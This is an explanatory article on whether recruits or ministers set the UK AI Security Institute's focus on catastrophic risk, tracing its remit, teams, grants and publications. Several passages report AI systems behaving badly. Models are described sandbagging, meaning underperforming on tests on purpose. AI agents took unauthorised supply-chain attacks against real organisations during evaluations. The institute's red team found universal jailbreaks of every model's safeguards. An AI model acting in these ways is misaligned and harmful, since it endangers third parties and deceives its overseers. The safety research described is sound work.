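# Staff backgrounds and the UK AI Safety Institute's focus on catastrophic risk

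## The institute and the question of who set its priorities

The UK AI Safety Institute is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023, and it has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025. It mainly studies frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of its work has concerned a few severe dangers, namely AI systems that help people carry out chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and AI systems that act on their own. This work later grew to include alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The institute has done much less on biased decisions, discrimination and loss of privacy.

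Critics attribute this balance to recruitment. The institute hired from AI companies and from the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, organisations and funders who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. Many in that community have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. Part of the movement treats severe AI risk as a leading priority. Other observers say the balance came from the ministers who created the institute and the commitments they made at international summits. Others attribute it to the work itself, since some tests need secret knowledge that only a government holds.

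### Legal status and history

In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), ministers wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or will do under pressure from a determined user. Evaluating a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment testing. No British law requires companies to hand over models for this, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements.

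Those agreements came under strain in 2026. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but the institute disclosed in a letter that nobody outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that with somebody else's technology "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

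Smith (2026) reported in October, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* on the commentary site UnHerd, that the government had tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow it to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the British framework.

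The institute grew out of a temporary body, the Taskforce, in these steps:

- **April 2023.** Sunak and his technology secretary announce the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million.
- **7 September 2023.** The Taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **November 2023.** At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turns the Taskforce into the institute. The research team becomes its core and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, stays on as chair.
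- **14 February 2025.** The institute changes its name.
- **July 2026.** Andy Burnham becomes prime minister and abolishes the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that had housed the institute. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for it passes to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The institute's own website still gave DSIT as its home in November.

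The Taskforce originally had two further jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability. Both stayed behind in DSIT when the institute began. The new body therefore started life with safety as its whole business, before it had made a single hire under its own name. (The AI Taskforce that Burnham set up in 2026 to run overall AI strategy is a separate unit.)

### Two families of risk, and one staff

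*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) divides the harms of AI into social harms, such as bias, loss of privacy and economic damage, and catastrophic harms, such as large-scale terrorism or the actions of autonomous AI systems. People arguing about the institute make much the same distinction, and usually call the harms that AI systems already cause "present-day harms". An example would be a program that screens job applications and marks down people with foreign-sounding names.

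Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. It may come from misuse, when people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. For example, someone with little training might follow a chatbot's instructions to make a pathogen. Catastrophic risk may also come from loss of control, when people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does.

The families overlap. Chatbots are already persuading people, and the AI Security Institute's home page features a large experimental study of this, published in *Science*. The institute also works on the use of AI for fraud and for producing child sexual abuse material, crimes that already have victims. Cyber misuse is now being reported too. On 30 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham told a parliamentary committee of evidence that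 AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry that forced services offline. The complaint that the institute neglects present harms is therefore too broad. A stronger complaint concerns bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, which arise when ordinary organisations use AI systems in ordinary ways without intending harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the division itself. They count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI as AI safety, whatever the size or timing of those harms, and they warn that a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and whom governments invite to speak. The institute's original remit was close to their position. In the founding paper, DSIT defined AI safety as covering harms to individuals and groups as well as to nations. It placed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "societal impacts", the institute's early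 name for its work on how AI affects individuals and society. A narrow remit therefore cannot explain the later balance of the institute's work. However, the founding paper hints at a division of labour. The institute was to take up research that others could not or did not do, and on societal impacts it was to build on existing work at bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute.

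The institute also cannot do everything. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. This is large for such a body; Mint's *AI oversight* puts the equivalent American agency's funding at $10 million a year. But the two kinds of risk require different work. To test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the institute needs access to the model before release and specialists who are allowed to handle sensitive knowledge. Finding out whether a model disadvantages some groups of users requires data on how people use it after release, and social scientists to interpret that data. If an engineer spends half a year building a test of hacking skill, that time is not available for work on discrimination.

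More money only partly eases this, because skilled people are harder to find than funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in October 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset, note that the institute pays less than private companies, and warn against spreading its staff across too many tasks.

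Commentators disagree about whether specialisation is a fault. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) records the criticism that such bodies concentrate on one sub-area and may neglect fairness and bias. It also records the reply that agencies for particular sectors are better placed to deal with most effects of AI, while the fastest-moving models justify a dedicated team. On that view, a thin programme on bias could be sensible planning. The strength of the reply depends on how well those other agencies do their work, and it leaves open who decided to divide the work this way.

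### What steering would mean

The claim that recruits steered the institute can mean anything from a conspiracy to the truism that staff affect what an organisation does. In a version that evidence could count against, recruits steered the institute if their own choices moved its effort further towards catastrophic risk than it would have gone if the same ministers, with the same money and facing the same technology, had hired equally able people from other backgrounds. Effort has to be measured by things an outsider can date or count, such as teams, published evaluations, grants and job advertisements.

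Staff do not steer an institute merely by sharing a minister's opinions or carrying out a programme that somebody else designed. Steering can also be legitimate, since governments hire experts partly to be told what matters. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, with helping to build the institute's research capability and "programme of work". This is good evidence that a recruit had influence, but it does not establish the direction of that influence, or whether somebody from a university statistics department would have built something different.

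Leung's career also shows how hard it can be to separate staff influence from ministerial direction, because until September 2026 she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had earlier held the adviser's post. The institute also advises the government. In his November evidence, Burnham quoted a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. If his government now orders more research on loss of control, a minister will have made that decision based on the staff's reasoning. Recruits could therefore influence the institute's priorities by choosing projects themselves or by persuading the people who instruct them, and a fair test has to look for both.

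### Three causal stories

The recruitment explanation is that ministers created a body with a wide remit, and its staff, who came from AI companies and the AI safety community, turned it towards the risks they already cared about.

The ministerial explanation is that ministers first settled on severe risks and then looked for staff who knew about them. A health ministry that wants a vaccination programme similarly hires immunologists, whose enthusiasm for vaccines is real but is not the cause of the programme.

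A third factor may also have produced both the staff and the agenda. The most likely one is the nature of the work. DSIT observed in 2023 that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems and that the leading AI companies did most of this testing internally. A government that wanted such tests would have had to recruit from a small pool, whatever its ministers or future staff believed about catastrophe. DSIT also argued that only governments could run evaluations bearing on national security, which would draw any state laboratory towards studying weapons and cyber attacks. The release of ChatGPT, which Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called "a Sputnik moment for humanity", could also have alarmed ministers and researchers independently. The need for access may have contributed too, since a body that depends on companies' goodwill may drift towards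 tests that the companies welcome.

Under each of these explanations, the institute would be likely to have many staff from AI companies and the AI safety community and an agenda dominated by catastrophic risk. The match between staff and agenda therefore cannot show which explanation is right. An observation favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under that explanation, and this match is highly and about equally probable under all of them. A more thorough count of CVs would establish the correlation more firmly but would not help to choose between the explanations. More than one could also be true. For instance, ministers could have picked the broad field and staff the projects within it.

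### Three tests

Telling the explanations apart requires evidence that would look different depending on which one is right. Three kinds are available: the order in which the priorities and the people appeared, what happened when one factor changed while the others stayed the same, and what staff chose to do on matters that ministers could have decided but had not.

| Explanation | Order in time | One factor changes, the others hold | Unused ministerial discretion |
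|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits changed the priorities | Early plans are broad, and the turn to catastrophic risk follows the recruits' arrival | The agenda shifts when leading staff leave, and holds when ministers change | Staff start catastrophic-risk projects that no minister requested |
| Ministers chose the priorities and hired to fit | Ministers name the severe risks before the main hires | The agenda shifts with new ministers, and holds when staff turn over | Staff keep to themes that ministers have already announced |
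| A third factor produced both | Agenda and hiring change together, after a change in the technology or the task | The agenda survives changes of staff and of ministers, and similar bodies abroad converge on it | Staff choose whatever only a government can do, including work on present-day harms |

The order of events is the easiest of these to establish, and it can rule out some explanations, because recruits cannot have caused a choice that ministers made before meeting them. Sunak received the heads of three AI companies in Downing Street in May 2023, before the Taskforce had a chair. But people can advise a government long before they join it, so the relevant date is when they first gave advice rather than when they were hired. If ministers took their priorities from outside advisers who were later hired, the strict claim that recruitment set those priorities is false, but the looser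 claim that the AI safety community influenced them could still be true.

A single factor rarely changes on its own. In July 2026 the prime minister and the institute's parent department changed almost at once, and Leung gave up her full-time posts two months later. If the agenda stayed the same after everything above the staff had changed, that would still count against the ministerial explanation. But it would not distinguish the influence of recruits from that of a third factor, because either would lead one to expect stability. Only a turnover of leading staff under the same ministers, or a comparable institute with a different kind of staff, can do that.

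The recruitment explanation is strongest where staff could choose their work without direction from ministers. On its careers page, the AI Security Institute offers researchers "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". This contrasts the institute with commercial laboratories but doesn't show how much freedom researchers have from ministers. A lack of ministerial instructions doesn't settle the question either, since a minister who likes the institute's direction has no need to give any. The best evidence would be cases where staff began work that no minister had mentioned and that equally able people from other backgrounds would probably not have pursued.

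## What the institute chose to study, 2023 to 2026

Between the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and May 2025, the institute and the people who created it publicly listed its priorities at least five times. Misuse and loss of control were on every list. Effects on society were on four of the lists but missing from the first test results the institute published.

### Five lists of priorities

The Taskforce opened the summit with demonstrations on four themes: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In the founding paper the same month, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named four areas for early evaluations and expected the list to expand as the institute grew. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report of 5 February, also named four areas for testing. In May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024)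 announced the first published results, from tests that staff had run in April on publicly available models. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is much longer than the earlier documents and covers research on solutions as well as testing.

| List | Misuse | Systems outside human control | Safeguards | Effects on people and society | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
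| Summit demonstrations, 2023 | Misuse | Loss of human control | None | Societal harm | Unpredictable progress |
| Founding paper, November 2023 | Dual-use capabilities, including cyber crime, chemistry, biology, persuasion and disinformation | Loss of control | System safety and security | Societal impacts | None |
| Progress report, February 2024 | Chemical and biological capabilities; offensive cyber capabilities | Autonomous systems | Safeguards | Societal impacts | None |
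| First results, May 2024 | Cyber; chemical and biological | Autonomous systems | Safeguards | None | None |
| Research agenda, May 2025 | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse | Autonomous systems; control; alignment | Safeguard analysis | Societal resilience; human influence | Science of evaluations; capabilities post-training |

The institute narrowed its focus on misuse between November 2023 and February 2024. At first the focus included persuasion and large-scale disinformation as well as weapons and hacking. By February the institute was concentrating on chemical and biological capabilities and on offensive cyber capabilities. Hogarth said these two areas "have been identified" as containing risks of significant large-scale harm, but did not say who had identified them. Recruits, ministers or intelligence officials could have made that choice.

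The gap in the May 2024 results is harder to interpret. DSIT had expected that the institute might evaluate societal impacts partly after a model's release, using data on how people use it. The institute had also only recently appointed Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead this work. The institute's first study of human influence, on whether people want AI to be more human-like, came out in September 2024. A late start would explain the gap as well as a low priority would. But testing a public chatbot for biased answers requires no secret knowledge, so an institute whose top priority was studying discrimination could probably have had some results by May.

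The balance of topics on the lists changed less than the critics' account might suggest. In 2023, one of the four evaluation areas concerned effects on society and another concerned loss of control. Of the eleven research headings in the 2025 agenda, two concern effects on people and society and three concern systems that escape human control. The content under the headings changed more. DSIT's 2023 examples of possible research for the institute included ways to analyse training data for bias and to reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants. The three teams the institute assigned to solutions in 2025 work on safeguards, control and alignment.

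As of 26 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had listed no agenda for the whole organisation later than its 2025 one in *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its posts. In June 2026 it still gave cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research areas, so the 2025 agenda seems to remain broadly in force.

### How the institute says it chooses

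In its 2025 agenda, the AI Security Institute names three factors that guide its choice of research areas. It looks for risks with the "potential to cause severe and widespread harm or pose threats to national security" and for risks "particularly exacerbated by the most advanced AI capabilities". It also favours solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation".

These criteria would produce much of the observed pattern by themselves. A biased hiring program could do widespread harm if many employers used it, but it would do badly on the second and third factors, because quite simple software can discriminate in this way and a university can study the problem without access to state secrets. A model that helped a novice make a pathogen would do well on all three. Whoever wrote the criteria therefore partly set the priorities, but the agenda is unsigned.

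The criteria also leave a lot to judgement. None of them concerns how likely a harm is. The institute says its list may change as it learns about the "severity and prevalence" of emerging risks, but it gives no rule for weighing a rare disaster against a common injury. The wording is also inconsistent. The institute introduces its six risk domains as risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "and" threaten national security, but the earlier passage has "or". Under the "and" version, a severe harm with no bearing on national security would not qualify. Some of the institute's own work on how chatbots affect their users would probably fail that test.

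The institute attributes changes in its programme to shifts in AI capabilities and risks, and to government and international priorities. It does not mention the convictions of its staff, but this is only weak evidence against the recruitment explanation, because an official document would be unlikely to mention them even if they had been decisive.

The agenda is also deliberately incomplete. The institute writes that, because its work is sensitive, "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". It withholds all details of its work on dual-use science, which concerns AI systems so capable at scientific tasks that they could assist misuse. This secrecy probably makes the institute look less focused on catastrophic risk than it is, since work on chemical and biological weapons is more sensitive than, for example, a survey of attitudes to chatbots.

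### The research programme of 2025

According to the agenda, staff had built more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber misuse, the hardest of which require roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. Because automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, specialists in hacking and in AI also work with the model directly and record how much human help it needs. The institute planned to add studies comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, to measure "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a would-be attacker.

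Three fields deal with the possibility that an AI system works against the people in charge of it:

- **Autonomous systems** staff test whether models have the abilities that such behaviour would require. They break a broad ability into smaller ones and build tasks for each. Their benchmark for self-replication, meaning a system's ability to copy itself across the internet, has 50 tasks. They also study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so hides what it can do.
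- **Control** staff assume that a model may be untrustworthy and ask whether monitoring and restrictions would still prevent serious harm. They concentrate on AI systems that developers use inside their own companies, where a system may have access to sensitive code.
- **Alignment** staff initially aim to ensure that systems stay honest as they pass human-level general intelligence and go on to superintelligence.

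The alignment programme fits poorly with a simple reading of the three criteria, because it concerns systems more capable than any that existed in 2025. The institute justifies it by arguing that methods for overseeing and controlling AI are likely to become unreliable as capabilities grow. Someone who doubted that forecast could apply the same criteria and spend the money elsewhere.

In May 2025, the institute called societal resilience, one of its two fields closest to present-day harms, "a new research activity for 2025" and described most of it in the future tense. Staff planned to use data, interviews and field observation to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI. The risks they hoped to model included overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs that endanger health, disruption to the labour market and instability caused by many AI agents interacting, but not bias or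 discrimination.

The human influence team was already running experiments. In one, a player acting as a detective tries to work out a second player's gender by chatting with them. The second player has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. The institute built a chatbot that can play either role, to measure how well AI reads people and misleads them. Its researchers were also interested in ordinary effects, such as emotional attachment to chatbots and whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers leaves people better or worse off.

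Even so, the institute partly justified the deception game by its relevance to catastrophic risk, calling the behaviours it measures "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". The institute also planned to use its expertise on human influence to study large-scale manipulation in cyber attacks. A project that uses social research methods can therefore still be meant to address catastrophic risk.

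### Teams, staff and money

According to the AI Security Institute, DSIT employed one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May, and Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff on its website. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, put the whole workforce at roughly 100, so at least one of the two figures must be imprecise.

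The labels on the AI Security Institute's papers and posts show how its staff are divided. In 2026 the labels were Alignment, Control, Cyber & Autonomous Systems, Engineering, Human Influence, Model Transparency, Red Team, Safety Cases, Science of Evaluations, Societal Resilience and Strategic Awareness. A Chem-Bio label also appears on posts from October. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

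These labels are only a rough guide to the organisation, because teams merge and change their names. The 2025 agenda treats cyber misuse and autonomous systems as separate fields, but the AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, invites applications to a combined Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. The Red Team now publishes the work on safeguards. Work on crime appears under Societal Resilience, although in July 2025 the institute was hiring for a separate criminal misuse workstream. The institute has also kept recruiting social researchers. In a 2026 advertisement with a June deadline, it described a Human Influence team that studies when, why and how frontier AI influences people's attitudes.

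Staff numbers or budgets for each team would be the best measure of priorities, but neither the 2025 agenda nor the 2024 progress reports include them. The best-known funding figures cover the whole institute. The Indian Express reported total government backing of £360 million as of May 2026, before the additional £120 million promised in October.

Grants to outside researchers allow a partial comparison of support for systemic AI safety and for alignment. In October 2024 the institute invited bids of up to £200,000 each for research on systemic AI safety, a programme meant to make society more resilient to AI. It announced 20 awards in April 2025, worth at most £4 million in total. Its Alignment Project had £27 million by February 2026, when it funded its first 60 projects. Some of that money came from partners outside the institute, so the gap in public spending is smaller than these figures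 suggest. But a field's ability to attract partners also affects how much work gets done in it, and alignment was far ahead in attracting them.

### Counting a year of publications

Publications are another measure of effort. Each post on the AI Security Institute's *AISI Blog* has a date and one team label. The count below groups every post dated 2025 by the label it had in April 2026.

| Team label | Posts in 2025 |
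|---|---|
| Organisation (partnerships, grants and other announcements) | 11 |
| Red Team | 7 |
| Control | 4 |
| Science of Evaluations | 4 |
| Cyber & Autonomous Systems | 2 |
| Human Influence | 2 |
| Societal Resilience | 2 |
| Engineering, Model Transparency, Safety Cases and Strategic Awareness | 1 each |
| **Total** | **36** |

Excluding the Organisation posts, 25 posts remain. Fifteen come from the Red Team, Control, Cyber & Autonomous Systems, Model Transparency and Safety Cases teams, which work mainly on misuse, on AI systems acting against instructions, or on defences against either. Four come from Human Influence and Societal Resilience, and one of these is about crime. The other six are about general tools, methods and forecasts.

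The share barely changes if the social side also includes two of the Organisation posts, which deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and with the systemic safety grants. It becomes six posts out of 36, about a sixth, compared with four out of 25. No post from 2025 mentions bias or discrimination in its title or one-line summary. The post closest to privacy covers an international exercise that tested, among other things, whether AI agents leak sensitive information.

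This count misses a lot. No post from 2025 has the Chem-Bio label, although the institute had been testing chemical and biological capabilities since at least April 2024. The first two posts with that label date from 26 October 2026. No post from 2025 has the Alignment label either, because the institute announced its alignment fund under Organisation and published its tests of models for misalignment under Red Team. Much of the institute's work never appears in a post because it goes privately to ministers, security agencies and AI companies.

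Posts also vary greatly in how much work they represent. The AI Security Institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) covers ten papers for a major machine-learning conference but counts as one post, as does an announcement of a software tool. A large experiment on persuasion may take more staff time than several such tools, so the count may understate the work on human influence. It also leaves out secret research, which is mostly on weapons and security, and so understates the work on catastrophic risk. Given both errors, the count cannot give an exact ratio, but it supports the claim that catastrophic risk received several times as much published attention as effects on society.

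One year is also too short to show much about trends. A simpler way to see how the subject matter changed afterwards is to count the posts with "cyber" in the title or summary. There were three among the 36 posts from 2025, and 12 among the 41 posts from 2026, up to 26 October.

### Test results since December 2025

The institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the report draws on two years of tests in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. The institute's red team could once find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, within minutes, but this took longer on later models. Protection still varied between companies, and the team found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

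Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* presented the improvement as the institute's claim. The institute has some stake in the result because it works with the companies on these safeguards. But it also continued to publicise failures. In May 2026 its red team told reporters that it had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, The Indian Express reported.

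Cyber capabilities dominated the institute's output in 2026. In April it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It found continued improvement on "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are contained hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those simulations. In May the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could finish on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

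These results suggest that the number of cyber posts grew because the models had become much better at hacking, so there was more to report. That improvement did not depend on anybody's background, and it also affected how long governments would have to prepare. In July the institute estimated that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

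By autumn, loss of control had become a practical problem in the institute's own testing. During what the institute called a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software or suppliers they rely on). It had also found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

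Critics could describe work on autonomous AI as preparation for a speculative future until the incident, when an AI system's unauthorised behaviour reached people outside the laboratory. The incident makes the institute's early investment in this work look more reasonable in hindsight, but it doesn't explain why the institute made that investment in 2023 and 2024, when no such incident had occurred.

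Research on chemistry and biology also became a little more visible. On 26 October the institute published a study of open-weight models that work with proteins. It tested whether removing hazardous material from the training data prevents a model from acquiring dangerous abilities. The method was effective and selective, but further training could undo it in some cases.

The institute continued to study ordinary users on a smaller scale. In April 2026 the Human Influence team published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, and found that it depends on how users phrase their input. In June the team released RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It covers five languages, in text and speech, and its questions are based on how real users raise the subject. The benchmark follows up on the institute's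 earlier survey of more than a thousand people, in which most British respondents agreed that an AI system should disclose that it isn't human.

Other studies dealt with how people use AI at work. In February the institute ran a pilot with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity in common tasks. In March the Societal Resilience team analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to find out what tasks the agents were performing.

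## The case that recruits' backgrounds set the priorities

The argument that recruits steered the institute starts with their backgrounds. Hogarth announced most of the early leaders in three progress reports between September 2023 and February 2024.

### The early leaders

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) introduced Yarin Gal, David Krueger and Oliver Ilott in its first progress report, of 7 September 2023. Its second report, of 30 October, added Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury. Hogarth announced Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield in February 2024. Details of two others come from the government's biography page, *Nate Burnikell*, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

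| Person | Previous post | Arrival | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | PhD student in AI at Cambridge, formerly a researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | April 2023 | Adviser to the technology secretary; helped to found the institute |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | June 2023 | Chair |
| Nate Burnikell | Civil servant on COVID-19, supply chain and Ukraine programmes | 2023, before the Bletchley summit | Head of Safety in the Taskforce; later led the research unit's strategy |
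| David Krueger | Assistant professor at Cambridge, working on deep learning and alignment | About August 2023 | Helped to scope the research programme |
| Oliver Ilott | Head of the prime minister's domestic private office | By September 2023 | Director |
| Yarin Gal | Head of a machine-learning group at Oxford | Announced September 2023 | Research director |
| Jade Leung | Leader of OpenAI's work on AGI governance | October 2023 | Chief technology officer |
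| Rumman Chowdhury | Chief executive of Humane Intelligence, formerly head of machine-learning ethics at Twitter | Announced October 2023 | Research director, working on societal impacts and safety infrastructure |
| Chris Summerfield | Professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford | Announced February 2024 | Research director for societal impacts |
| Geoffrey Irving | Leader of Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team | April 2024 | Research director, later chief scientist |

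Only Leung and Irving came straight from an AI company. They and Krueger are the only ones whose previous jobs, as the government described them, mainly concerned the safety or governance of very advanced AI. Krueger and Chowdhury had left by February 2024.

Hogarth's background is harder to classify. According to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?*, he had reportedly invested in more than 40 startups, many of them in AI. He had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. The 2022 edition cited a survey in which 69% of machine-learning experts wanted more work on AI safety, so he knew of the concern before he took the job.

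Rajkumar's start date is uncertain. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar joined DSIT in April. But when Rajkumar resigned in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years. That would put his arrival in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. He may have rounded up, but if the figure is right, an AI researcher was already advising the government when it first became alarmed about chatbots.

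Hogarth said less about the rest of the team. In September 2023 he listed five places where its researchers had worked:

- DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory
- Microsoft
- Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control
- the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on "societal-scale risks"
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on keeping advanced AI beneficial to people

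Three of the five entries on Hogarth's list belong to the AI safety community, which is the clearest sign that the early research team drew on it heavily. However, Hogarth did not say how many people came from each, so an entry could represent just one researcher.

The AI Security Institute still describes its staff mostly by where they used to work. Its website mentions "senior alumni" of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, but most of its technical staff are not publicly named, so outsiders can't work out what share came from AI companies or the AI safety community. The table lists ten people whom the government most wanted to advertise or whose posts were too senior to keep anonymous. They are a poor sample of the staff, although they probably had more say over the institute's priorities than anyone else there.

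### Years of frontier AI experience

Hogarth measured the team's growth by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which he called "our core KPI". When he arrived, DSIT had one AI researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. The total passed 50 within 11 weeks, reached 150 by the end of October and was 168 in January 2024.

If the January total covered the 23 technical researchers the institute then had, they averaged just over seven years of experience each. Modern large language models had not existed that long, so the total must include older or broader work in machine learning. Hogarth did not publish how he counted the years. In February 2024 he credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, while Irving wrote later that year that he had ten.

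Under this measure, an engineer with ten years at an AI company adds ten to the total, whether she tested chatbots for dangerous behaviour or made them faster. A lawyer with 20 years of discrimination cases and a social scientist who has studied how benefits offices use software to detect fraud both add nothing. A manager who wanted to raise the figure quickly would hire experienced people from the few organisations that had built or studied the largest models.

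But a microbiologist who specialised in anthrax or a veteran of the intelligence services would also add nothing to the measure. It undervalued experts on weapons as well as experts on discrimination. It favoured people who understood AI models, and it supports a claim about AI companies better than one about the AI safety community. It also dates from the Taskforce's first weeks, when Hogarth was trying to prove that a government could hire such people. He quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying that nobody in government could get AI oversight right.

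### The critics' case

In September 2023 Politico reported on the influence of effective altruists over Sunak's AI plans. The critics it drew on included Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute; Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London; and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse). Kemp's inclusion shows that someone can take extreme risks seriously and still object to a small movement having so much influence over how a government deals with them.

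The government disputed that the movement had this influence. Haydn Belfield, another Cambridge researcher on existential risk, replied that events had changed but the lobbying had not. There is good evidence that events had changed. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as panicking in June 2023, after hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence letter about the "risk of extinction from AI".

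That letter also weakens Belfield's reply. The Center for AI Safety published it, so the AI safety community had helped to produce one of the events that alarmed ministers. By September, the Taskforce had made the center a partner and employed at least one researcher who had worked there. But the letter was public persuasion, open to anyone who could gather the signatures, and it came out before most of the recruits had arrived. It is evidence that the community influenced the government, but only indirect evidence that recruitment did.

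Spiked's polemic *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) makes the accusation more bluntly. It says that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and that Silicon Valley billionaires bought respectability for a set of obscure subcultures, including effective altruism. Its main evidence is how quickly the subject rose in British politics, but the subject would also have risen quickly if ministers had been reacting to ChatGPT.

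In *Whose Safety?*, a scholarly version of this case, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI companies, non-profits and government safety institutes now decide which risks researchers measure, and have drawn political attention away from harms such as racial discrimination. They say that those who define safety also decide "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". The argument requires only that the people defining safety share a background, which researchers can study. Those people need not conspire or even prefer one group of victims over another.

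### Two research communities

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) is a major source for the account of AI safety as a culture of its own. Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where its members meet and work: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism and the study of existential risk, had become one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and so keep bringing its ideas to the people who debate and regulate AI.

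The career advice is most relevant to the institute. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce risks from AI and goes to work on language models at a technology company. A government that recruits from that company may hire her for her engineering skill, and she would bring her convictions with her. Because the study is qualitative, it cannot show how many people have entered the British government this way.

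Two larger studies used published papers to measure how far safety research and ethics research have grown apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

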